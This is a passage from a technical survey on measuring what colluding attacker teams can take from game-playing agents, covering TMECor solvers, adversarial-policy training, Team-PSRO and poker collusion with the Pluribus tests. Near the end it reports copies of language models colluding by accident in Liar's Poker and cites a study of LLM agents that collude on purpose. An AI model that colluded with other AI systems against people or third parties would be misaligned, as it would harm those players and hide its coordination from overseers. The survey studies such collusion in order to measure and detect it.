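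Once the graph is built, a tester can find the best response to a fixed agent in one backward pass, even though the attackers keep their cards private. To find the TMECor value, Zhang, Farina and Sandholm use the kind of regret-based learning used in Pluribus. They calculate regrets for the coordinator, so the regrets include what the attackers could have gained by changing their strategies together. The game also has only two sides, so the average strategies converge to the TMECor value.

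The amount of computation depends on *k*, the number of private states the members could be in, given what is public. For two attackers who could each hold any of four cards, *k* is 4 + 4 = 8. At any point, the coordinator has either ruled a private state out or assigned it one of *b* actions, so there are up to (*b* + 1)ᵏ combinations of belief and prescription. If all actions are public, as in poker, splitting each choice into a series of two-way choices lowers this to 3ᵏ, apart from a factor that grows much more slowly.

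In Kuhn poker, a small poker game, the team's graph has 6,711 links with four cards, 336,944 with six and 15.6 million with eight. With twelve cards, it no longer fits into 60 gigabytes of memory. Long betting sequences enlarge the graph much less than extra cards do. A version of Leduc poker with two ranks and up to five bets per round has 775,148 possible endings, but its graph has only 4.2 million links because *k* is 4. In Texas hold'em, each attacker could hold any of 1,326 two-card hands, so *k* starts at 2,652 for two attackers, and the method is unworkable without drastic simplification.

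### What coalitions win in the benchmark games

In three-player Kuhn poker, each player pays one chip, gets one card and can bet one more chip. Three-player Leduc poker adds a public card and a second round of betting, with raises of 2 chips in the first round and 4 in the second. In Goofspiel, players bid cards for prizes that everyone can see. In Liar's dice, players roll dice in secret and make rising claims about all the dice until someone challenges. The loser of the challenge pays the winner 1.

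The table shows the TMECor values that Farina and colleagues computed for two players against a third. The averages over seats are calculated from their figures. Kuhn and Leduc values are in chips per hand for the two attackers combined.

| Game | Victim in seat 1 | Seat 2 | Seat 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn, 3 cards | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kuhn, 4 cards | 0.0379 | 0.0265 | −0.0417 | 0.008 |
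| Kuhn, 12 cards | 0.0664 | 0.0380 | −0.0140 | 0.030 |
| Leduc, 3 ranks, 1 raise per round | 0.2765 | 0.3450 | 0.2926 | 0.305 |
| Leduc, 4 ranks, 1 raise per round | 0.1422 | 0.1420 | 0.0850 | 0.123 |
| Goofspiel, 3 ranks | 0.2534 | 0.2534 | 0.2534 | 0.253 |
| Liar's dice, 3 faces | 0 | 0.2562 | 0.2840 | 0.180 |

The figures for single seats combine the effect of collusion with the advantage of the seat. In four-card Kuhn poker, a perfect player in the third seat wins 0.0417 chips per hand even against two colluders. Averaging over the seats removes this advantage, because a player who rotates through them against equally good, independent opponents should break even. On that baseline, the average is the loss the agent can't avoid. This loss is tiny in four-card Kuhn but almost a third of the opening payment in three-rank Leduc. It is zero in three-card Kuhn, so anything an agent loses there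 is avoidable.

Results from full-size poker are usually reported in thousandths of a big blind, the larger of the two forced bets. Kuhn and Leduc have no big blind, so 0.305 chips is not directly comparable with those results.

The size of the deck also affects the game's value. Farina and colleagues describe their three-rank Leduc deck as having three suits, but their game has 4,500 possible endings and a value of 0.293 with the victim in the third seat, both of which match Zhang and colleagues' two-suit version. With three suits, that value falls to 0.215. Zhang and colleagues also give 1.252 for a Goofspiel game that Farina and colleagues value at 0.252. The difference of exactly 1 suggests that the two groups count points from different zeros.

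Larger coalitions can do more damage. Zhang, Farina and Sandholm solved six-player Liar's dice with two-sided dice and found that a lone player in the last seat loses 0.333 per game to five allied opponents. If the player in the fourth seat joins the lone player, the two lose a combined 0.265 to the other four. With three players on each side, the side with the last seat loses 0.072.

### How many plans the attackers need

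In four-card Kuhn poker, the attackers need between one and three plans for an optimal attack, depending on the victim's seat. In three-rank Leduc with the victim in the third seat, they earn 63 percent of the optimum with one plan, 84 percent with two and 96 percent with three, but need many more for the last few percent. Attackers who accept slightly less than the optimum therefore have little to memorise. For nine-card Leduc, Zhang, An and Černý's program ran 1,022 iterations and ended with a mixture of 63 plans.

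Attackers who use a single plan don't need a shared coin, because only one of them randomises. The value of the best single plan is therefore a lower bound on the TME value, which assumes separate coins. In three-rank Leduc with the victim in the third seat, this bound is 0.184 chips per hand, so a shared coin gains the attackers at most 0.109.

The same check casts doubt on a published result. For twelve-card Kuhn poker, Zhang, An and Černý report that the team loses 0.055 chips per hand with separate coins (the TME) and 0.014 with a shared one, a difference of 0.041. But Farina and colleagues found a single plan that loses only 0.023 in the same game. The true TME value must be at least that good, so the shared coin saves the team at most 0.009 chips per hand. The program that computed the TME probably stopped at a suboptimal strategy.

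### Run times and precision

Farina and colleagues solved three-rank Leduc in 44 seconds with the victim in the first seat, 7 minutes 30 seconds in the second and 5 minutes 20 seconds in the third. The two earlier algorithms they tested could not solve it within six hours. With the victim in the third seat, the program solved 227 pricing problems, so each took at most 1.4 seconds on average. Computing a best response to one fixed agent should therefore take much less time than computing the TMECor value.

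The next table gives run times from Zhang, Farina and Sandholm, with the victim in the third seat. They stopped each method when its error fell below 0.01% of the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs.

| Game | Private states (*k*) | Belief graph | Column generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc, 2 ranks, up to 5 bets per round | 4 | 25 s | over 6 h |
| Leduc, 3 ranks, 9 cards | 6 | 0.05 s | 46 s |
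| Liar's dice, 4 faces | 8 | 1 min 28 s | 3 h 19 min |
| Kuhn, 8 cards | 16 | 32 s | 0.3 s |
| Kuhn, 12 cards | 24 | out of memory | 1.4 s |

The belief graph is better when the attackers have few possible hands, and column generation is better when they have many. A tester can calculate *k* in advance to choose between them.

Zhang and colleagues also made column generation faster by letting the master program keep either member's part of a stored plan and choose a new random strategy for the other member. In the bridge endgame, where *k* is 141, the new version took 53 minutes, while the older one did not finish in six hours.

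A solver's run time means little unless its precision is also given. In nine-card Leduc, a player can lose at most 7 chips and win at most 14, so the payoff range is 21. Zhang, An and Černý's program took 87 seconds to get within 1 percent of that range and 82 minutes to solve the game fully. But 1 percent of the range is 0.21 chips, about as much as the team value of 0.215. A tester should convert the permitted error into chips and compare it with the loss being measured.

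### How hard the problems are in general

In game trees with private information, computing either the TME or the TMECor value against a single adversary is NP-complete. Goofspiel is an exception, as Farina and colleagues show that its TMECor value can be computed in polynomial time, so the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the tree's size. Goofspiel players have no secret hands dealt from a shuffled deck, and the links between the attackers' decisions are simple enough for a compact linear program. Kuhn, Leduc and Liar's dice do not meet this condition.

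The problem becomes harder if the agent under test is itself a team, such as a pair at bridge. Zhang, Farina and Sandholm prove that computing the TMECor value is then Δ₂ᵖ-complete, so a computer could do it in polynomial time with an instant solver for NP problems. Computing the TME value is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, so even such a solver would probably not be enough.

Approximate Nash equilibria are easier to find. Anagnostides and colleagues gave an algorithm for games between a team and one adversary. Its running time is polynomial in the size of the game and 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error. The team members repeatedly make small changes to their strategies that improve their payoff against the adversary's best reply. When no small change helps much, a linear program finds a strategy for the adversary that completes the equilibrium.

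Such a scheme is practical for moderate precision, but each further decimal place makes 1/ε ten times larger. For very high precision, Anagnostides and colleagues show that the problem is complete for CLS, a class of continuous search problems with no known fast general method. Their proof needed large teams, but *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2025) extends it to two players against one, the smallest case that matters here. It also gives a game of this size whose only Nash equilibrium involves irrational probabilities.

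In a symmetric game between two teams of three, finding an equilibrium in which both teams play alike is PPAD-complete, as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in general games. If a widely held conjecture is true, no method that has both teams follow the same learning rule can reliably reach an equilibrium in polynomial time.

### Why a Nash equilibrium is not the worst case

A tester might be tempted to use the fast Nash algorithm to estimate what a coalition can take. But the algorithm may stop at an equilibrium that pays the attackers much less than the TME, and even the TME leaves out what a shared coin would add. In ascending order, the attackers' payoffs are

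any Nash equilibrium ≤ TME ≤ TMECor ≤ TMECor with shared cards.

The payoff at a Nash equilibrium is therefore only a lower bound on the unavoidable loss. It also gives no information about the avoidable loss, because the algorithm computes the adversary's strategy without using the agent under test.

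## Training a team of attackers when the game is too large to solve

Exact methods can solve small card games but not full-size poker, driving simulators or video games. There, a tester has to train attackers by reinforcement learning and measure how much they take from the agent. The procedure has four steps:

1. Freeze the agent under test so that it no longer learns.
2. Give all the attackers the same reward, for instance their joint winnings.
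3. Train them together against the frozen agent.
4. Pause at regular intervals to measure the agent's average payoff in new games, and plot its loss against the amount of training.

Attackers are easier to train when the agent they target is frozen. *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy* (2023) explains that, for a single attacker, a fixed opponent is part of the environment, so ordinary reinforcement learning applies. Peng, Zheng and colleagues extend this to a group of attackers in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They also argue that freezing is realistic because the developer of a driving system, for example, cannot retrain and re-test it quickly enough to respond to an attack.

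The measured loss is a lower bound on the true loss. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) tightens such a bound by training three attackers separately, with different methods and starting points, and reporting the largest gain. It tests one attacker at a time, but the same approach works for teams. If the loss is still rising when the training budget runs out, the final measurement is probably too low.

The bound applies only to the total loss. To get the avoidable part, a tester has to subtract the TMECor value, which is an estimate in a large game. If that estimate is too low, the avoidable loss comes out too high.

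### Why attackers who keep their own winnings often fail to ally

Step 2 matters because attackers with separate rewards may never find the attack. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020) studied this in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, using a game called Matching, which is the odd-one-out game with rescaled payoffs. If all three players match, each gets ⅓. Otherwise, the odd player gets 0 and the other two get ½ each. One player always makes the same choice, while the other two learn by shifting probability towards actions that earn them more. These two could get ½ each by both making the opposite choice, but unless they start out doing so, they end up copying the fixed player and get ⅓ each.

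The odd-one-out game shows how much this depends on the reward and the starting point. Suppose A always picks heads and C picks heads with probability *y*. With separate rewards, B's average payoff is 1 − *y* for heads and 1 − 3*y* for tails, so B moves towards heads whenever *y* > 0.

With a shared reward, the pair averages *y* − 1 if B picks heads and 2 − 3*y* if B picks tails, so tails is better whenever *y* is below ¾. Two attackers who both start out picking heads more than three quarters of the time still settle on heads.

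Hughes and colleagues also generated 1,000 random three-player games with two actions each. In 54 percent of them, one player could follow a fixed strategy that left the other two in a social dilemma, where both would gain by cooperating but greed or fear gave each a reason not to. These dilemmas were more common when the fixed strategy was more predictable, so a frozen, predictable agent may be especially good at keeping separately rewarded attackers from cooperating.

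The same thing happened in a longer game called Gifting. Each of three players starts with five chips and on each turn must give one away or discard it. The player with the most chips at the end wins 1, and players who tie share it. Two players who swap chips can win ½ each, but three independent learners learned to discard everything and tied at ⅓ each. When Hughes and colleagues replaced one learner with a program that copied a second learner's moves, the second learner began giving chips away, and the two shared the win. Learners also formed alliances when they could sign binding contracts.

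Separately rewarded attackers may therefore take nothing from an agent because they failed to ally. A scripted partner, like the copying program, helps check this.

Some independent learners do collude. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) describes programs that maintain a profitable arrangement at a third party's expense by punishing any member that departs from it. The programs use Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action. In *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, Nisan and Zerah (2026) prove that a broad class of learners cannot collude in a market where sellers compete on price, but that collusion is possible for some learners that merely do as well as the best fixed action. A tester who wants to model separately owned attackers should therefore try several learning rules and let the attackers remember earlier rounds.

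### Rewarding harm or gain

Training attackers on a shared reward works when they have a single owner, but it can overstate what attackers with separate owners would achieve. Zhang (2025), in *Co-opetition Equilibrium in Adversarial Team Games with Heterogeneous Utilities*, illustrates this with the game of chicken. Two teammates earn 6 each if both back off and nothing if both dare. If only one dares, it earns 7 and the other earns 2. Training on the total would teach both to back off, for a total of 12, but each would earn more by daring if the other backed off. If a mediator privately tells each what to do, the best plan that neither would gain by breaking earns them a total of 10.5 on average.

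Rewarding attackers only for harm causes a different problem in games that are not zero-sum. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) describes a coin-collecting game in which such attackers learned to collect no coins. Every victim then scored zero, so the test results were the same for a victim that had scored 0.13 in training and one that had scored 0.93. When the attackers had to play rationally, the weaker victim scored 0.42 to 0.50 and the stronger one 0.84 to 0.85.

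Rational attackers can still find serious weaknesses. In the cooperative cooking game Overcooked, a policy scored 240 when paired with a copy of itself, but only 4.6 when paired with a partner trained with this method to expose the policy's weaknesses.

Even when attackers should aim to harm the victim, they may learn too slowly if their reward is the victim's score with the sign reversed. Peng and colleagues point out that such attackers receive mostly negative feedback early in training. They instead rewarded attackers for damaging the victims and delaying their task, and tested both rewards in the video game StarCraft II and a driving simulator.

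With eight victims fighting eight opponents, training attackers on the new reward lowered the victims' win rate by about 80 percentage points, compared with about 20 for the reversed score. On a simulated highway, the figures were 90 and 25. On the hardest StarCraft map, both rewards lowered the win rate by about 90 points. A tester who used only the reversed score would have greatly underestimated the loss in the first two cases.

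With two attackers in the eight-against-eight battle, training also took fewer episodes to converge with the new reward (2 million) than with the reversed score (18 million).

### What joint training can still miss

Attackers who share a reward may still get stuck in a poor convention, because they explore separately. Suppose A always picks heads, and B and C have also settled on heads but each try tails in 5 percent of rounds. The pair averages −0.85 when B tries tails, because C is usually still on heads, and −0.05 when B stays with heads. Tails therefore looks worse to B, even though the best attack is for B and C both to play tails.

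The attackers cannot tell from their shared reward whose move was good, which researchers call the credit assignment problem. B and C both try tails in only one round in 400. Five attackers would all deviate at once in only one round in 3.2 million, if an attack needed that.

A trainer that scores pairs of moves can use those rare rounds to learn that two tails earn 2. Many methods avoid scoring every combination of moves because the number of combinations grows so fast. QMIX, which Peng and colleagues used, scores each attacker's action separately and combines these scores into a team score that cannot fall when an individual score rises. This constraint prevents QMIX from representing the game exactly, because tails is B's better move only if C also picks tails.

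*Leveraging Team Correlation for Approximating Equilibrium in Two-Team Zero-Sum Games* (2024) presents a method that updates teammates one at a time and guarantees that the team's reward keeps improving. The method cannot move two attackers who are stuck on heads, because each update must improve the reward.

Attackers may also fail because they behave too much alike. Trainers often use one neural network for the whole team, which makes learning more stable but can prevent the attackers from taking different roles. In another game from Hughes and colleagues, a player whose choice differs from the other two wins 1, and if all three match, each gets ⅓. Two attackers can win the full 1 against a stubborn player if one copies it and the other does not. If both follow the same policy and randomise separately, their best option is to copy it with probability ¾, which gives them an expected total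 of ¾. An equal share for two players is ⅔, so they achieve only a quarter of the possible gain. Trainers can fix this by giving the network an input that identifies which attacker it is controlling, or by using a separate network for each attacker.

### What the attackers know

During training, a tester can use information that the attackers won't have in the test. In a common design, a "critic" network receives all the information in the game, including every attacker's private cards, and predicts how much the team will earn. This makes each attacker's feedback less noisy. The tester removes the critic before the test, so each attacker acts only on what it can see. If the attackers still share their observations during the test, the result applies to a coalition that can communicate.

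Attackers may also know something that the agent does not. *Beyond Bayesian Nash* (Aggarwal and How, 2026) studies a capture-the-flag game in which three agents search for a flag that two defenders guard. The defenders know which of three places holds the flag, while the searchers have only a rough idea of the odds. A search strategy that does well on average may fail if the flag is nearly always in a place the searchers thought unlikely. Searchers trained to limit their largest shortfall did substantially better in the worst case than those trained to do well on average. A tester should therefore report the loss for each hidden state as well as the average loss.

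### Coordinated attackers against trained teams

Peng and colleagues strictly limited the attackers, which controlled neutral units or cars that could not attack the victims directly and saw only part of the scene. The victims had trained alongside neutral units that moved at random, and Peng and colleagues then froze the victims' policies. The table gives the victims' win rates.

| Victims' task | No attack | Under attack |
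|---|---|---|
| One soldier against one | 100% | 4% |
| One large unit against 30 small ones | 100% | 10% |
| Eight soldiers against eight | 95% | 8% |
| Mixed squad of ten against ten | 96% | 0% |
| Three cars on a highway, three attackers | 100% | 12% |
| One car at an intersection, three attackers | 72% | 28% |

Peng and colleagues varied the number of attackers on three StarCraft maps, and several attackers did more damage than one on all three. This doesn't show that coordination caused the extra damage, because additional units can get in the way without working together. They also found that a cooperative team failed much more often if just one of its members acted at random. A comparison with the same number of separately trained attackers would show how much of the damage requires coordination.

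*Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives more direct evidence that coordination matters, though its attacker interferes with the victims instead of adding opponents. The attacker first disrupts one member of a team and then the members that come to help. Policies trained against attacks on one agent at a time could not withstand this attack.

### Growing a pool of attacks with Team-PSRO

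A single trained attack measures the loss of one frozen agent. If the developer retrains the agent after each attack, the tester needs attackers who do well against many possible replies. McAleer, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *Team-PSRO for Learning Approximate TMECor in Large Team Games*, build a pool of them. PSRO stands for policy-space response oracles, an earlier method for two players. The team version works as follows:

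1. Start a pool of joint policies for each side. A joint policy specifies how every member of a team plays.
2. Let every joint policy in one pool play every one in the other, and record the average payoffs in a table.
3. Solve the table as a two-player zero-sum game. The solution tells each side how often to use each of its joint policies.
4. For each side, train a new joint policy against the other side's mixture and add it to the pool.
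5. Repeat from step 2 until the new policies earn no more than the mixtures already do.

This is column generation in which both sides add plans and reinforcement learning replaces the exact best response. If training always found a best response, the mixtures would converge to a TMECor. Someone testing a frozen agent needs only the training in step 4, with the agent replacing the other side's mixture.

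A variant called Mix-and-Match also combines members from different joint policies. Ten joint policies for two players give 100 pairs without further training, but the program has to measure more payoffs.

McAleer and colleagues first tested the method with exact best responses in four-player Kuhn poker, which had 566,280 possible endings, and in a small version of Liar's dice. The method needed fewer best responses to find approximate TMECors than an older method that trains against the opponents' average play. But they report that progress in Kuhn poker could stall indefinitely.

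They then used reinforcement learning in a football simulator, where each team had four trained players and a built-in goalkeeper. Each method trained for 1.5 billion steps with three random seeds. Both versions of Team-PSRO beat self-play in direct matches and had a better goal difference against the simulator's built-in teams.

McAleer and colleagues did not measure how exploitable the football teams were, because they considered trained best responses too inaccurate in such a complex game. Their results therefore show that the teams play well, but not how badly a specialised opponent could beat them. Strong players can still be highly exploitable. *SUB-PLAY* (2024) cites attackers that beat AlphaGo-style Go programs more than 77 percent of the time but lose to ordinary amateurs.

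The training method also greatly affects how often a team wins. *Computing Ex Ante Equilibrium in Heterogeneous Zero-Sum Team Games* (2024) introduces H-PSRO, a version of PSRO for teams whose members have different abilities. Its project page gives win rates in StarCraft against teams trained by three other methods. H-PSRO won 85, 59 and 100 percent of games, and Team-PSRO won 10, 20 and 95 percent. A tester who had used only Team-PSRO would have thought the first two opponents were hard to beat.

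### Turning the team into one player

Another approach is to rewrite the team game as a two-player game and use established two-player methods. In the coordinator model behind the belief graph, each instruction gives an action for every card that a member might hold, so six cards and two actions produce 2⁶ = 64 possible instructions. *A Generic Multi-Player Transformation Algorithm* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) instead adds an artificial chance event before each of the team's moves. This event selects one possible card, and the coordinator chooses an action for that card alone, so there are only 6 × 2 = 12 branches.

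Qiu and colleagues report that this was 168 to 694 times faster than earlier methods in three versions of Kuhn poker and one of Leduc poker. They also solved a five-player game.

In the smaller tree, the coordinator knows only the card of the member it is currently acting for, so it forgets one partner's card when it moves for the other. Zhang notes that a team that can talk only before play is equivalent to a single player with imperfect memory, but the standard guarantees for regret-based learning assume perfect memory. Finding a team's best response is also NP-hard, so a compact tree is unlikely to remove the difficulty. A tester should check the method's answers against exact values before relying on its speed.

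### What theory guarantees about learning attackers

The main theoretical results concern adversarial team Markov games. In a Markov game, the players' actions determine their rewards and the game's next state, and later rewards usually count for less. In the adversarial team version, several players with the same reward face one adversary who loses what they gain.

*Efficiently Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Markov Games* (Kalogiannis, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2022) gave the first polynomial-time algorithm for finding an approximate Nash equilibrium in these games. As in games whose state doesn't change, the team members improve their policies in small steps, and a linear program then completes the equilibrium. The running time depends on the sum of the players' action counts, not their product. For five attackers with ten actions each, the sum is 50 and the product is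 100,000.

This algorithm requires the rules of the game as input. *Learning Equilibria in Adversarial Team Markov Games* (Kalogiannis, Yan and Panageas, 2024) showed that players can also learn an equilibrium from the states and rewards they observe, if they take turns updating their policies.

Both guarantees concern Nash equilibria, so the team may still earn much less than the TMECor value.

The problem is harder if the agent under test is itself a team that keeps learning. In *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games*, Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026) prove that finding a Nash equilibrium between two teams of two is PPAD-complete, even to moderate precision. They say this explains why some natural learning methods fail to converge in such games. Freezing one team avoids this particular difficulty.

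### Controls for a learned attack

Theory doesn't guarantee that trained attackers find the best attack, so a tester has to check the training method by experiment. A small game with a known answer is a good place to start. *Learning Large-Scale Competitive Team Behaviors with Mean-Field Interactions* (2025) first measured exploitability in a version of Rock-Paper-Scissors with a known equilibrium, where trained opponents gained only 0.002 and 0.004 against the two teams. In a larger battle game, they gained 4.7 against one team and 26.1 against the other. The paper lists limited exploration as one of several possible explanations for the higher figure.

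Attackers who had learned nothing would gain almost nothing against a good agent, so the tester should also include an agent with a known weakness. In the odd-one-out game, the attackers should win 2 per round from an agent that always picks heads, whatever strategies they start with. They should then come close to the exact best-response values in Kuhn and Leduc poker. Training can fail, as it did in Leduc, where attackers trained by self-play guaranteed themselves less than half of the TMECor value.

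To measure the effect of coordination, a tester can run the same number of attackers under three conditions: acting at random, trained separately for their own rewards, and trained together. Both trained groups should have the same information and total training. If the jointly trained group does no better than the others, either coordination doesn't help against this agent or the training failed to find a coordinated strategy that does. Results from the games small enough to solve can help tell which explanation is right.

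Results also vary between training runs. *Adversarial Policies* (2019), an early work on single attackers, reports the median, minimum and maximum win rates over five seeds. The best run gives the lower bound on the loss attackers can cause, while the spread indicates how much luck it took to find the attack. If only one run in ten finds a large loss, the loss is still real, but a test with fewer runs could easily have missed it.

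The tester should retest the best run in new games, because the highest of several noisy results tends to be too high. If the result is a win rate, 1,000 new games give a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points.

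## Measuring and detecting collusion in poker

In fixed-limit Texas hold'em, each player has two private cards and combines them with public cards. Players can call a bet, raise it by a set amount or fold. Two partners who never see each other's cards can still take money from a third player, mainly by raising together.

### How partners squeeze out a third player

Suppose the pot holds 4 chips and B bets 1. A has a hand that wins one time in five. If we ignore later bets, A risks 1 chip to win 5 by calling, so a call earns ⅕ × 5 − ⅘ × 1 = 0.2 chips on average. Now suppose C acts before A and raises to 2 chips with a worthless hand. A must risk 2 chips to win 7, so a call loses ⅘ × 2 − ⅕ × 7 = 0.2 chips on average. A does better to fold, but loses the 0.2 chips that calling would have earned without the raise.

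A lone player would not raise with C's hand, because B will probably win the 2 chips. If B and C pool their winnings, C can raise anyway and fold to B's next bet, and the chips stay with the pair. *Collusion Detection in Sequential Games* (Mazrooei, 2012) describes the full version of this tactic, in which partners raise and re-raise until everyone with a middling hand has folded, and then the weaker partner folds too.

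Partners can also play softly against each other. While A is still in the hand, C can hold back a raise that would drive out its partner B, because the pair wins if either of its hands beats A's. Once A has folded, soft play no longer changes the pair's total unless the house takes a share of the pot, in which case a smaller pot means a smaller fee.

### What sharing cards adds

By sharing cards, partners learn which of them should stay in and how likely their hands are to improve. Suppose C needs one more heart for a flush and can see four of the thirteen hearts. Nine of the 47 unseen cards are hearts, so the next card completes the flush 19 percent of the time. If B reveals two hearts, the chance falls to 7 in 45, or 16 percent. If B reveals two cards of other suits, it rises to 9 in 45, or 20 percent.

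Colluders gain more from sharing cards in games where players hold more of the deck. Yan (2010) points out in *Collusion Detection in Online Bridge* that an honest bridge player knows 25 percent of the cards during the bidding, while partners who exchange hands know 50 percent. If they defend, they know every card as soon as the declarer's partner lays their cards face up on the table. In hold'em, two partners who share cards know only four private cards out of 52, but five partners at a six-seat table know ten.

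### How Pluribus was tested

Brown and Sandholm tested Pluribus in six-player no-limit hold'em, where players choose the size of their bets. Thirteen professionals, each with more than $1 million in career winnings, took turns playing in groups of five against one copy of Pluribus, for 10,000 hands over 12 days. Each player kept the same alias throughout, so the others could study that player's habits without knowing their identity. The professionals divided $50,000 according to their results, which paid them $0.40 to $1.60 per hand.

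Pluribus won 48 mbb/game (thousandths of a big blind per hand), with a standard error of 25. The two-sided 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −1 to 97. Brown and Sandholm used a one-sided test and found a 2.8 percent probability of a result at least this good by luck alone.

In a second experiment, two other professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus. The copies, which could not deliberately collude, won 32 mbb/game on average, with a standard error of 15.

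Both results depend on a correction for luck called AIVAT. Kim and Sandholm (2026) note in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* that Pluribus's uncorrected result in the main experiment was a loss. AIVAT uses a value function, which estimates how much each player can expect to win from a given position. When a card is dealt, AIVAT compares the new estimate with the average estimate over all the cards that could have been dealt, and subtracts the difference from the player's result. It makes a similar correction for the random choices of any player whose strategy it knows. These corrections reduce the noise, and they don't favour any player because they average zero.

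In *Playing the Player*, a white paper from a company that built its own poker program, Paterson and Sanders (2025) call the Pluribus result contentious and regard money won as the only real measure. But 10,000 hands are too few to measure winnings reliably, since the program's results varied by as much as 180 mbb per hand between stretches of that length.

The correction is sound only if the evaluator fixes the value function before seeing the hands. Kim and Sandholm demonstrated this by tuning a value function on the Pluribus data itself. With one tuned function, all 14 players appeared to win more than 2,000 mbb per hand, which is impossible in a zero-sum game. They stress that the original result was correct.

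### What the Pluribus result leaves untested

Pluribus's opponents in the main experiment had reason to play for themselves, because they did not know who was behind the other aliases and earned more by doing better individually. A test of collusion would instead need partners who know each other, have time to prepare, and share a prize.

The experiment with five copies of Pluribus does not fill this gap. The copies played against one human, so the experiment did not measure how much a group could win from Pluribus.

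Brown and Sandholm could not have found a successful alliance in the data either. AIVAT cannot correct for human players' choices because their strategies are unknown, and the remaining noise was too large to establish any individual professional's win rate.

Pluribus plays a fixed strategy, so attackers could in principle prepare a joint plan against it. Brown and Sandholm withheld the code because people play poker for money, so outside researchers cannot train attackers against the original program.

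### How researchers test poker agents now

Many current tests of language models at poker have only two players. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes Game Arena, which Google DeepMind and Kaggle run and which compared 28 models in 29,932 two-player poker matches of 100 hands each. Poker was one of ten games but accounted for 72.5 percent of the spending on model calls. Plomecka and colleagues leave broader coverage of games with more than two parties to future work.

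*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026) gives each model 5,000 two-player hands against a strong poker program and corrects the results with AIVAT. *PokerSkill* (2026) uses the same opponent to test models given a library of poker advice. GPT-5.5 cost about $0.30 per hand in that set-up, so 100,000 hands would cost about $30,000 for a single seat.

In *Interactive Benchmarks*, Yue, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had the same six models play 500 hands together at each of ten six-seat tables. The best model, Gemini-3-flash, won an average of 31.8 chips (318 mbb) per hand, with a standard deviation of 424 mbb between tables. The standard error is therefore about 134 mbb, more than five times that of the Pluribus experiment, which is too large to detect a moderate loss to a colluding pair.

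Smaller samples can produce implausible rankings. *Implicit Strategic Optimization* (2026) compares models at six-player tables and in 100 two-player hands against Slumbot, an established poker program. Against Slumbot, Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, won 2.785 big blinds per hand, while GPT-5 won 0.12.

The information that models receive also limits which alliances a test can reveal. In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), six model instances share a table, but each decides using only the current state of the game. Without a record of earlier hands, a model cannot learn which players have been helping it, although it could still follow a plan in its instructions.

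Copies of one model can collude by accident when they fill the other seats at the table. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) reports a probable "subtle form of collusion" between language models in Liar's Poker, a bidding game about hidden digits. Each model based its bids on its own digits and assumed that the others did too, so they interpreted each other's bids correctly. A tester who wants independent opponents should use different models or check how much the copies help each other.

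A direct test of collusion would give two players a shared reward and compare their joint winnings with those of two independent players. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) studies colluding pairs of language models, but in the bluffing game Liar's Bar. The most detailed measurements for poker come from much older programs.

### Training a pair to collude

Mazrooei and colleagues trained colluders for a shortened form of three-player limit hold'em, with two betting rounds and three public cards. They changed each colluder's payoff from its own winnings *uᵢ* to

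*uᵢ* + λ*uⱼ*,

where *uⱼ* is the partner's winnings and λ is the weight on them. With λ = 0.9, a chip won from the victim is worth 1 to a colluder, but a chip won from the partner is worth only 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. Soft play and squeezing follow from these payoffs, and nobody has to program either one.

The strategies came from self-play with the same kind of regret-based learning that Pluribus used. Each training run also produced a strategy for the third seat, which learned to lose as little as possible to the pair. The thesis gives the pair's joint winnings against a player with a normal strategy, averaged over the seats:

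| Weight on partner's winnings (λ) | Pair's joint winnings (mbb/game) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 9.8 |
| 0.9 | 58.7 |
| 0.99 | 53.1 |
| 0.999 | 52.7 |

A weight of exactly 1 would match the pair's real aim, but the colluders would then be indifferent about which of them won, and Mazrooei explains that they would act at random once the victim had folded. With a slightly lower weight, each colluder would still rather win than let the partner win, so their play looks more believable.

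The 2013 paper gives the advantage at λ = 0.9 as 53.08 mbb/game, which is the thesis's figure for λ = 0.99. The seat-by-seat results in the thesis average to 58.7 for λ = 0.9, so the paper's number probably comes from the wrong row. Both figures are for the pair, and each member gains a little under 30.

The player seated to act last has a large natural advantage. The next table separates that advantage from the effect of collusion at λ = 0.9, in mbb/game for the two players combined.

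| Colluders' seats | Without collusion | With collusion | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | −276.4 | −259.8 | 16.6 |
| 1 and 3 | 181.7 | 282.8 | 101.1 |
| 2 and 3 | 94.7 | 153.1 | 58.3 |

When the partners sit in seats 1 and 3, the player in seat 1 loses 299 mbb/game instead of 95 so that the player in seat 3 can win 582 instead of 276. If each kept their own winnings, they would need a side payment, or would have to trust each other to return the favour when the seats rotated.

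The victim's average loss of 58.7 is a lower bound on what a colluding pair could take from the normal strategy. The colluders had trained against a third player who defended itself in a way the normal player does not, so attackers trained against the frozen normal strategy might have found a better plan.

Even a loss of this size is hard to measure in an experiment like the one with Pluribus. A tester would compare the agent's results in a match against colluders with its results in a match against independent players. If each match had 10,000 hands and a standard error of 25, the difference between them would have a standard error of about 35, and a true loss of 59 would be only 1.7 standard errors from zero. With 100,000 hands in each match, the standard error of the difference would fall to 11.

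### What honest and colluding players earned

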